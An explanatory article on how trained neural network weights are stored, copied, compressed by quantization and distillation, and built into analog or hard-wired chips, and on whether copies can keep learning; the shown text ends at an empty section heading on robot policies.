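# Copying trained neural network weights into computers and robots, and whether the copies can still learn

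## What trained weights are and what changes after training

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which can then be saved in a file. Anyone with the file can load the weights onto another machine, such as a server, phone or robot. The copy then behaves as the original does, but it may or may not be able to keep learning.

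A copied neural network can still learn, because copying removes nothing from the weights that further training would need. But most copies in use keep the weights they arrived with, because they run without a training process that would change them. Whether a particular copy learns depends on its weights, the device's computing power, and what the operator (whoever runs the copy) permits. For example, a warehouse robot may have weights that could be trained for a new task but an onboard processor too weak to train them. A data centre has enough computing power, but its operator may still leave the weights unchanged for months.

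### A function with adjustable numbers

Programmers write the rules for most software, but for some tasks nobody knows what rules to write. The *Introduction* to the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a phone that must recognize the word "Alexa". The microphone takes roughly 44,000 measurements a second, and no one can state a rule that maps them to "yes" or "no". Engineers instead write a program whose output depends on many parameters, which the textbook compares to knobs. A learning algorithm then searches for settings that give the right answers on a large set of labelled recordings. With other settings, the same code would respond only to "Apricot". A file of these settings is worth copying because they determine which word the program responds to.

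A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, combines the results and passes a number on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of one such connection. According to the report, the first layers of a network for images might come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The edge detectors emerge as training adjusts the weights, without an engineer writing them.

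### One training step, and the same calculation without it

A network with a single weight can show the adjustment. Suppose a robot must move its arm x centimetres, and the network outputs the number of motor turns as w × x, where w is the weight and starts at 3. When a human demonstrator moved the arm 2 cm, the motor made 10 turns.

The network's prediction is 3 × 2 = 6 turns, which is 4 too few. The loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, is here the square of the error: 16. Next comes the gradient g, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For this loss it is 2 × (prediction − target) × x, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger weight would lower the loss. The training program then applies the update

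w ← w − ηg

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.05 the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The prediction for the same movement rises to 7.6 turns and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 4.28, and further steps would carry it towards 5, the value that fits the demonstration exactly. Large networks undergo the same procedure with billions of weights at once. The first and longest phase of training a general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, by the figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

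If an engineer stops training when the weight is 4.28 and copies the network into a second robot, that robot will compute 4.28 × 3 = 12.84 turns to move 3 cm, when the correct number is 15. This is inference, which uses the same forward calculation as a training step but leaves out the update. Nobody has supplied the correct figure of 15, so the robot computes no loss or gradient and the weight stays at 4.28. Every later movement will therefore fall short by the same proportion.

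If somebody records the right answer and runs the update on the second robot, the gradient is 2 × (12.84 − 15) × 3 = −12.96 and the weight moves to about 4.93. The formula uses only the current weight, an example and a learning rate, so a copied 4.28 changes exactly as the original 4.28 would. Practical training algorithms also keep extra numbers for each weight, called the optimizer state. A plain copy usually lacks these numbers, but training can start without them.

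Copies of networks of realistic size can also learn new tasks, even when someone else trained the original. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere took copies of Qwen3-8B, a language model that anyone may download, and trained them on three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. Each task had only 500 training examples. One method used the model as it stood before each task as a teacher for the model being trained, and its final scores on all three tasks matched or exceeded those of the untouched copy. The other methods did less well, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training.

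In robotics, the network that turns observations into actions is called a policy. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs movements. Developers usually build one by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work, which pair each image and instruction with the movement that followed. A VLA uses the same arithmetic as the motor example, with far more numbers, and its weights can be stored in a file as easily as a chatbot's.

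### How a machine stores the numbers

Engineers call a saved file of weights a checkpoint. Some checkpoints hold only the weights, while others also include the data needed to resume training where it stopped. The size of the file depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each weight.

| Format | Distinct codes per weight | Size of 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 4.3 billion | 32 GB |
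| 16-bit | 65,536 | 16 GB |
| 8-bit | 256 | 8 GB |
| 4-bit | 16 | 4 GB |

Four bits allow only sixteen codes, so a 4-bit file typically stores a small whole number for each weight and one shared multiplier, the scale, for a group of weights. If the scale is 0.8, the motor weight of 4.28 becomes code 5, which the machine reads back as 4.0. Storing weights with fewer bits this way is called quantization, and it loses some accuracy.

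Coarse storage also makes learning harder. If the weight starts at 4.0, the 3 cm example gives a gradient of −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update would raise the weight to 4.18. The nearest available value is still 4.0, so the stored weight would not change. Training programs therefore tend to keep the weights in 16 or 32 bits while adjusting them, and developers round the result afterwards for release. A robot that carries only the 4-bit file can run the network well enough but is poorly suited to training it.

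### Two senses of "learn"

People who disagree about whether deployed AI can learn often mean different things by "learn". Some mean learning in the weights, which is a lasting change in the numbers themselves. Others mean learning outside the weights, where the system behaves differently because of something in its current input or a stored memory, but the numbers stay the same.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes facts learned in the weights from facts supplied in the prompt. A model is trained on twenty facts, one after another, and then asked questions that do not contain them. Any correct answer that training made possible must come from the weights. For comparison, the original, untrained-on-these-facts model is given the fact in its prompt along with the question. Both models may answer correctly, but when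 the fact is removed from the prompt, the original model answers as it did before, because its weights have not changed.

The memory features of commercial chatbots work through the prompt rather than by changing the weights. When Claude appears to remember a user, it is drawing on a separate database of stored chat information, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. An operator can delete a harmful document from such a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

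The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats persistence as the mark of learning after release, because extra computation may improve one answer but usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards. It distinguishes three places where a system can keep what it has acquired. Weights take the most resources to update and give the most stable recall. External memory is easy to write to, but is useful only if the system retrieves the right item. The context window, the text a model can take in at one time, is the quickest to use and the first to disappear. A stored note can therefore last through many sessions without any change to the weights. Weight changes can also be temporary, as in one method from the Berkeley comparison that adjusts the weights while processing a single input and then resets them.

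Learning outside the weights can greatly improve results. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave a language model with fixed weights 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each, and let it write short rules for itself after every attempt. When the model was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate reached 1.6 times that of the same model without notes. When it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure, its success rate reached 2.6 times that of the model without notes. The comparison model could already search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents, so the gain came from the notes. However, the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the notes stayed available across repeated attempts at the same task, so part of the improvement may come from recalling a solved case.

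Claims that AI "stops learning" can refer to its weights or its behaviour. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was not "a model that continuously learns as it's deployed", IEEE Spectrum reported. This is most naturally read as a claim about weights. So is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's statement that deployed models learn nothing from their conversations, which explicitly excludes memory and document lookup. An article in Transformer goes further, concluding that a model with fixed weights "can't actually learn from its mistakes". That follows from the article's definition of learning as a change in weights, but it is too strong if learning is judged by behaviour, since the banking agent failed less often after writing down what had gone wrong.

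The best-known complaint is broader: Patel (2025) wrote in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that language models "don't get better over time the way a human would". Patel, a podcast host, was describing his results from more than a hundred hours of building small language-model tools for his production work. He grants that a model improves within a session after he has rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but objects that the improvement is lost when the session ends. He does not think notes can make up for this, and compares them to teaching the saxophone by giving each new pupil instructions written after the last one failed. He is therefore claiming that learning outside the weights is too weak a substitute, which is a matter of degree that better memory systems could change.

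So far, the banking result is evidence against his view for work that can be reduced to written rules, but the Berkeley comparison is more favourable to it. In that comparison, a method that rewrote the model's prompt raised its score on the finance task by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain was gone after the prompt was rewritten again for biology.

Forecasts of continual learning do not always mean that a model's weights will change. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that "prosaic" continual learning will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, by which it means that models will make better use of stored notes. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That phrase leaves open whether the weights would have to change, so two people could disagree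 about whether the same product proved him right.

### Training, release and replacement

A model's weights rarely change during use because developers usually fix them before deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes four steps: developers train the model, fix its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. In its example, people use an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, for months while its weights stay the same. Eventually the developers collect feedback, then train, test and release a second version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the process into more stages, including data collection before training and system integration after it, when developers add filters, web access and other software around the model.

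Keeping the weights fixed takes no special procedure, because the operator runs inference without updating them. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights during the conversation, but the developer may later use the remark to train the next version. The product can therefore learn from use through new versions, even though each version stops learning at release.

Operators have reasons besides the cost of computing to keep a released model's weights fixed. After the release of a 4-bit checkpoint, benchmark results, security reviews and integration tests accumulate, and each refers to those exact codes and scales. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model learn is that these approvals would no longer apply, ahead of the processor time required. Transformer also points out that if every piece of user feedback changed the weights,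 bad actors could easily push a model towards racism.

Developers can make a new version of a model without training it from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes updates through fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on an existing model, which avoids repeating the longest phase. Transformer overstates the case when it says that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material, and the same article later describes cheaper workarounds.

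Versions have also become harder to tell apart. In a 2025 interview covered by The Decoder, Altman recalled that OpenAI used to train a model, release it, and then train a new big one. By then it was also making incremental updates under one name, as with GPT-4o. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that companies disclose little about how often they do this. The operator can replace the file on its own servers, so someone who uses a model over the internet may get different weights from one week to the next without notice. A robot that stores its own file keeps the old weights until somebody installs new ones.

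## How weights are copied, how exact a copy is, and hardware that prevents copying

Installing new weights on a server or a robot is mostly ordinary file copying. The training program first exports the weights, writing them from the training machines' memory to a file. A large model is spread across many chips during training, so the program has to gather the pieces and put them in an agreed order. A short header lists the name, dimensions and number format of each block of weights, which other programs need in order to interpret the rest of the file.

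The sender then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula derives from every bit of the file. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces a 256-bit fingerprint for a file of any size, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits in the fingerprint. After the transfer, the recipient applies the same formula to the received file. If the fingerprints match, the two files can be treated as identical. An attacker who can also replace the published hash can tamper with the file undetected, so careful publishers sign their hashes with a secret key.

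The recipient's program next reads the header, reserves memory and loads the weights into it, where the code that runs the network can use them. Engineers usually test the copy on a few inputs with known correct outputs, because a hash of the weights cannot detect a mistake in the code.

Copies of copies stay exact because computers store weights digitally. A memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and the circuit that reads it treats any voltage close to the level for 0 or 1 as that value. Small voltage errors are therefore not passed on to the copy, whereas noise built up each time a cassette tape was copied. If the motor weight of 4.28 from the earlier example is copied from machine to machine a thousand times, the last machine holds the same 32 bits as the first.

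### What has to travel with the weights

The recipient needs the items below as well as the weights to run a model. A wrong version of an item can do more harm than a missing one, because the model may still run with the wrong version.

| Item | What it does | What goes wrong without the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Specifies the layers, their connections and the calculation in each | Loading fails if the dimensions differ; if only a calculation differs, the model runs but its outputs are poor or meaningless |
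| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered pieces, called tokens, and back | The numbers stand for the wrong pieces of text, so the model produces gibberish |
| Input normalisation | Scales pixels, joint angles and other measurements to the range used in training | The model misreads its inputs, usually with no error message |
| Instructions | Give the model its role and rules, in the format it met during training | The model answers, but out of role or in the wrong form |
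| Surrounding software | Adds search, tools, memory and filters, or a robot's motor controller and speed limits | The model lacks abilities or protections that the developer tested it with |

Suppose the motor network learned from distances in centimetres, and an engineer copies its weight to a robot whose sensor reports millimetres. For a movement of 3 cm, the input is 30, and the network outputs 4.28 × 30 = 128.4 turns instead of 12.84. The arm runs into the end of its track, although every bit of the weight is correct and the hash matches.

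### File size and transfer time

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. One trillion parameters at 8 bits, or one byte, each make a file of 10¹² bytes, which is 1 terabyte (TB). A link of 10 gigabits per second carries 10¹⁰ bits each second, so the transfer takes

(8 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (10¹⁰ bits per second) = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. At 16 bits per parameter the file doubles to 2 TB and the time to about 27 minutes. A model for a robot may be far smaller. Eight billion parameters at 4 bits take up 4 GB, which a household connection of 100 megabits per second delivers in 5 minutes and 20 seconds. Real transfers run somewhat slower, because addressing and error checks use part of the link and a disk may not keep up.

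If every machine that has the terabyte file sends it to one new machine at full speed, each round takes 800 seconds, and ten rounds put the file on 1,024 machines in about two and a quarter hours. Training the same model might take sixty days, about 6,500 times as long as one transfer, and occupy a data centre throughout. Training can cost billions of dollars, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026).

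Running the copy requires at least a terabyte of fast memory to hold the terabyte of weights, roughly the combined memory of eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Someone could duplicate the file a thousand times in an afternoon, but would need about eight thousand of these chips to run all the copies at once.

### Why identical weights can give different answers

Two copies with the same weights can answer the same question differently, most often because operators deliberately let chance affect the output. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Operators usually have the program draw a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. An operator who wants repeatable answers can instead choose greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token.

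Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't, because computers round their results and so the order of additions can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. The next number above 1.0 in this format is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 1.0 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.0. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

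A network adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and the chip divides these additions among parallel units. The order of the additions can change with the type of chip, the number of chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that on a single chip the batch size is the factor that matters, because other people's requests run alongside the user's own and can change the order. Suiche, in *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, describes a one-line test of the effect, which multiplies a whole table of numbers at once, then row by row, and checks whether the results are equal.

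In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues analysed why language-model services can answer the same prompt differently. Their analysis appeared in *Connectionism*, the blog of Thinking Machines, a new AI laboratory. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes their main conclusion that nearly all these services vary in their answers mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. Services that use other kinds of processor have the same problem. The researchers also wrote replacement routines whose results do not depend on the batch size, and used them to get repeatable output from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B.

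To measure how much such differences matter, Yuan and colleagues ran four language models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers to a given question had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point.

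Models that write long chains of reasoning are affected most because one changed token can change everything after it. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word and the two answers diverged. The two models in the study that do not write such chains varied by less than 2 points on the same competition.

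The researchers' remedy keeps the stored weights at 16 bits but does the arithmetic in 32. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that a model should not be forced to give one fixed answer, because its range of possible answers is part of how it works. An engineer who wants to know whether two machines hold the same model should compare hashes, since a difference in their answers proves little. On a robot that runs its own policy, rounding probably matters less than variation in the camera's images, which are never exactly the same twice.

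### Weights that belong to one device

Rounding leaves the stored weights intact, and an engineer can remove its effects by fixing the order of the additions. Some hardware would tie the weights themselves to one device. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls digital computation "immortal" because the same model can run on different machines and so outlast any one of them. This requires a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. He suggests that computers that learn what to do could instead use low-power analog circuits and exploit the quirks of each device. This would make the computation "mortal", because the learned knowledge would be lost with the device.

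*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) defines the distinction more exactly. A processor's instruction set is the list of basic operations that every processor in its family can carry out. A computation is immortal if it consists entirely of such operations, because any machine that can perform them can run it. Every other computation is mortal. By this definition, a language model that produces different words on different chips is still immortal, because its additions are standard operations that the chips perform in a different order.

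Analog weights can fall outside this definition because the weight is a physical property of a component. One such component is the memristor, whose conductance (how easily it lets current through) an engineer can set with voltage pulses. If the inputs are voltages V₁, V₂ and so on, and the weights are conductances G₁, G₂ and so on, the current in a shared output wire is

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

The circuit thus multiplies and adds through its physical behavior, without fetching weights from a separate memory. In the motor example, a conductance of 42.8 microsiemens could represent the weight 4.28, and 0.3 volts could represent an input of 3 cm. The current would then be 12.84 microamperes, representing 12.84 turns.

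Suppose the amplifier that reads this current on robot A has an unnoticed flaw that makes its readings 10% too low. If robot A learns from demonstrations on its own hardware, training raises the weight until the movements are correct, at about 5.56, because 5.56 × 0.9 gives the correct value of 5. If an engineer copies 5.56 into robot B, whose amplifier works properly, the arm moves 11% too far because the weight was compensating for robot A's flaw. In a large analog network, training may have adjusted millions of weights to compensate for flaws that nobody has measured.

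Today's analog chips seldom learn this way from the start. Engineers typically train the network in software on ordinary servers and then write the weights into the chip, as *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) describes. The weights in the chip never exactly match those in the file. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) explains that, for one kind of memristor, the circuit adjusts each conductance repeatedly until it is within an accepted range of its target. A narrower range leaves smaller errors but takes more rounds of adjustment.

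More errors arise once the chip is in use. In phase-change memory, another way of storing analog weights, the conductance drifts over time and every reading contains noise, according to *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026). The converters between digital and analog signals also round the values they convert. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) identifies these converters and the writing of the weights as the main sources of error.

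Engineers often correct for such errors chip by chip. *OpenMENA* (2025) presents an open-source circuit board for memristors and a method that writes the weights to the chip, then runs training examples through it. Further training adjusts other parts of the network, such as the constants added to the chip's outputs, to compensate for that chip's errors. The adjusted values presumably suit other boards less well. *Hardware-conscious Software Training for Deep Neural Network Inference Accelerator Chips* (2026) includes the flaws of the chip's amplifiers in the training calculation, but tests the idea only on simulated circuits and a tiny network that classifies iris flowers.

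Differences between devices mean that each new copy has to be retrained, which would be expensive for a product sold in large numbers. *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework* (2026) describes an alternative that exposes the system to a wider range of device behaviour during training. The trained system then recognised spoken digits with 92.4% accuracy on memristors it had not been trained on, without any adjustment. This is a limited kind of copying, however, because training doesn't change how the memristors transform the signal, so the researchers had to transfer only the trained final layer.

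*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) presents a method that keeps a language model's original weights fixed on the analog arrays and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, to offset the hardware's errors while learning a new task. The method also accumulates small changes until they are large enough for the device to register, which avoids the rounding problem that kept the 4-bit motor weight at 4.0. In tests on the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, it improved training even when each component had as few as 20 distinguishable levels. Analog copies of a useful language model therefore look feasible, but unlike digital copies, they need correction for hardware errors.

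### Reading analog weights back out

None of these chips is mortal in Hinton's full sense while an exact file of its original weights remains on a server. The strong claim concerns weights a device learned in place that exist nowhere else, but even those might be recoverable. If an engineer applies a voltage to one input of an array and leaves the others at zero, the output currents reveal all the weights attached to that input. An array with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs holds nearly 17 million weights, but 4,096 such measurements would cover them all.

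*Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* reports measurements of this kind on an analog array. The researchers tried four sets of test inputs, including one in which all but one of the input lines were active, and estimated the weights statistically from the output voltages. One calculation assumed an ideal array, and another allowed for interference between neighbouring wires and voltage loss along them. The researchers then used small images of handwritten digits to compare the real array's outputs with those calculated from the estimated weights.

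This approach also corrects for the faulty amplifier. Copying robot A's conductance of 5.56 directly would give robot B the wrong weight. The amplifier's output reflects both the conductance and the flaw, so measuring it gives 5.56 × 0.9 = 5.0, the value robot B needs. This measurement is harder if the flaw changes with temperature, or if the engineer can reach only the network's first inputs and last outputs. A designer could add connections to the layers in between, but they would take up some chip area and use some energy.

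In *Hinton*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor the gears to ascension (2023) expects that scanning a chip and then training the copy to imitate the original would give a closer replica than imitation alone, but not an exact one. Hinton himself accepts that imitation, a form of distillation, is possible, but calls it slow and painful. In practice, what matters is how much accuracy the copy keeps and what resources the transfer requires. The experiments so far concern small arrays, or networks that began as digital files, so they do not settle these questions for a large network that learned on its own analog hardware.

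Researchers also disagree about whether mortal hardware is worth building. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require it, and stresses its advantages given problems such as climate change. Hinton thinks large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, partly because it allows exact copies.

### Models built into the circuit

Digital chips can also be built with weights that cannot be changed. A processor normally has to read all of a language model's weights to produce each token, and moving them from memory takes time and energy. At one byte per weight, producing 17,000 tokens a second for one user with an 8-billion-weight model would require moving 136 terabytes every second. *Ankhdjet* (2026) explains that if the weights will never change, a manufacturer can build them into the circuit that does the arithmetic.

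Taalas, a Toronto company, has done this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform that its HC1 chip uses a single transistor to store four bits of weight data and perform the related multiplication. The chip is fully digital, so it avoids the drift and programming errors of analog weights. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports that it produced about 17,000 tokens a second per user in Taalas's own test, nearly ten times the speed of the best competing systems. He also concedes that its answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on ordinary chips, because HC1 compresses its weights to 3 and 6 bits.

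Once the production templates exist, the factory can make many chips with the same model. A finished chip runs only the model it was made for, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), so a new model requires new chips. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next, and Taalas says it needs about two months to turn a new model into hardware. A company vice-president told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as a customised production run. If so, the delay may deter customers more than the cost.

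Larger models need several chips. Taalas expects its next generation to hold 20 billion parameters per chip, so a trillion-parameter model would take about 50. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a denser design for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The design encodes the weights in the paths of the metal wires above the transistors, and each chip carries a different part of the model. *Ankhdjet* is free software that makes the approach available to people without a chip company by converting weights restricted to three values into a chip layout. The first test chips are due in 2027.

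Keeping weights changeable takes extra hardware. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) estimates that in superconducting circuits, which have no electrical resistance, a version with programmable weights needs 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as a hard-wired one, plus storage for the weights. The ratio may be quite different for ordinary silicon. The hard-wired approach has attracted commercial interest. DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* reports that the chipmaker AMD has bought Taalas and plans to use its technology alongside AMD's own AI processors.

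A hard-wired model can still be changed in limited ways. HC1 has some rewritable memory alongside its fixed weights, and Bajic says it supports LoRA adapters, the most common kind. A robot maker using such a chip could therefore send out a new adapter as a small file, but would have to replace the chip to change the fixed weights.

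## Compressing a model to fit a smaller device

The copy on a phone or robot is often not exact, because the developer has shrunk the model to fit the device's memory. Even a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is more than many onboard computers can spare. Most developers use quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. They can also train a smaller network to imitate the original (distillation) or remove some of the original's weights (pruning).

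### Rounding each weight

For a weight w and a scale s, the code q is

q = round(w/s)

Compression divides each weight w by a scale s and rounds the result to the nearest integer, q. The device reads the weight back as s × q, so neighbouring recovered values are s apart. Rounding changes w/s by at most half a unit, so the recovered weight differs from w by at most s/2.

Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.07 and the codes run from −7 to 7, which uses fifteen of the sixteen codes that 4 bits allow. The scale is then 0.07/7 = 0.01. A weight of 0.034 divided by the scale is 3.4, which rounds to 3, and the device reads it back as 0.03. The error is 0.004, within the limit of 0.005.

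One unusually large weight can spoil this. If the layer also contains a weight of 0.7, the scale has to increase to 0.1, and 0.034 rounds to 0, as does every other weight between -0.05 and 0.05. Each group of weights, often 128, therefore has its own scale, so an outlier harms only the weights in its group. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds just an eighth of a bit per weight.

*VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of having fewer weights share each scale. The tests used π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. With 3-bit weights and one scale for all the weights that feed a given output of a layer, the model succeeded in at most 20% of attempts. With a scale for every 64 or 128 weights, it succeeded in 96 to 99%, about as often as the 16-bit original. At 4 bits, the grouping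 made no visible difference.

Rounding each weight to the nearest value the compressed format can store requires no data, but two popular refinements use a few hundred example inputs. AWQ rescales the weights that are multiplied by the largest inputs, so that rounding changes them less. GPTQ rounds the weights in stages, adjusting the remaining ones to offset the errors from rounding.

### Training with the rounding in place

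Engineers call all of this post-training quantization because they round the weights of a finished model. In quantization-aware training, the model keeps learning while its weights are rounded. The program computes each prediction with the rounded weights but applies updates to a full-precision copy, because updates too small to change a code would otherwise be lost. If a weight rises from 0.034 to 0.036, its code changes from 3 to 4, and other weights can change to offset the remaining errors. After training, the developer keeps only the codes and scales.

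This takes far more computing power. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) describes the required infrastructure as comparable to that of the original training. The method can also change the model in unintended ways, which is one reason to combine it with distillation.

### Imitating the original's outputs

In distillation, a network called the student learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over the possible outputs y:

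L = Σ P_teacher(y) × ln(P_teacher(y) / P_student(y))

Say that a teacher completes "put the spoon in the" with "cup" at 70%, "bowl" at 20% and "jar" at 10%, and the student gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 ≈ 0.085.

If training moves the student to 65%, 23% and 12%, the loss falls to about 0.006, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. An ordinary training example would record only that the right word was "cup", and would push the student towards giving that word a probability of 100%. The teacher's probabilities also show that a spoon is more likely to be in a bowl than in a jar.

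Researchers at Nvidia used distillation to repair models that they had rounded to a 4-bit format. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with quantization-aware training on ordinary examples. On held-out text, a 49-billion-weight model retrained on ordinary examples predicted the next word as well as the original, with a loss of 0.408 for both. But its probabilities differed far more from the original's than the distilled version's did, with a KL divergence of 0.311 against 0.004. Ordinary retraining also lowered the score of a 7-billion-weight model whose skills came largely from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The original solved 63.5% of the AIME 2025 competition problems, the rounded model without retraining 58.7%, the ordinarily retrained one 46.1% and the distilled one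 62.0%.

A student with a different architecture receives none of the teacher's weights, so adapters made for the teacher will not fit it. It is trained to match the teacher only on inputs the developer chose, and the loss does not force the two to agree on others. It may therefore lack a rare skill, or a refusal that those inputs never triggered, and a much smaller network may not have the capacity to learn everything the teacher can do. Nvidia distilled a student only on programming, and it recovered its mathematical ability as well. But that student began as a rounded copy of its teacher and already had the ability, unlike a small student trained from scratch. Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so a rival without the weights file can use it too.

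Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, or removes whole rows, columns or layers. Removing a layer saves memory and time on any machine, but scattered zeros save them only if the file format and the chip can skip the zeros. This is partly why quantization is more common.

### Language models at 4, 3 and 2 bits

Compressing a language model's weights to 4 bits each with a good method reduces its performance only slightly. Below 4 bits, the loss depends heavily on the model's size and the method. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The scores below are averages across six benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning.

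| Model | Bits and method | Score | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 72.5 | |
| | 4, GPTQ | 71.6 | +12% |
| | 4, AWQ | 73.2 | +8% |
| | 3, GPTQ | 67.1 | +49% |
| | 3, AWQ | 45.7 | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 74.8 | |
| | 4, GPTQ | 74.6 | +4% |
| | 4, AWQ | 74.1 | +14% |
| | 3, GPTQ | 74.7 | +19% |
| | 3, AWQ | 68.4 | +33% |

Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. Plain rounding to 4 bits lowered the smaller model's score by 11 points but did not lower the larger model's. On easier tests of general knowledge and common sense, even the 3-bit models lost less than 5 points.

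A 4-bit Qwen3-4B produces tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit version, but it took longer to finish one of the benchmarks (292 seconds, against 285) because it generated more text.

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta used AWQ to round the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model to 3 bits. Its score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average reasoning grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. Much of the extra reasoning was second-guessing. In 139 of its 265 failures, the rounded model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, which the original did only 19 times. The rounding mostly affected the points where the model was already unsure how to continue, and there it chose words such as "wait" or "but" more often. Lowering the probability of these words, without changing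 the weights, reduced this kind of second-guessing error by up to 58%, so part of the lost ability was evidently still in the 3-bit weights.

Two bits allow only four codes per weight, and *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that models compressed this far by standard methods give nearly random answers. The paper's own method, which includes further training, keeps 90% of the 16-bit model's accuracy on question answering. *Right On Q* (2026) gets its largest gains at this precision by training the rounded model on its own long answers, where small errors would otherwise build up over thousands of tokens.

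### Robot policies: error and delay

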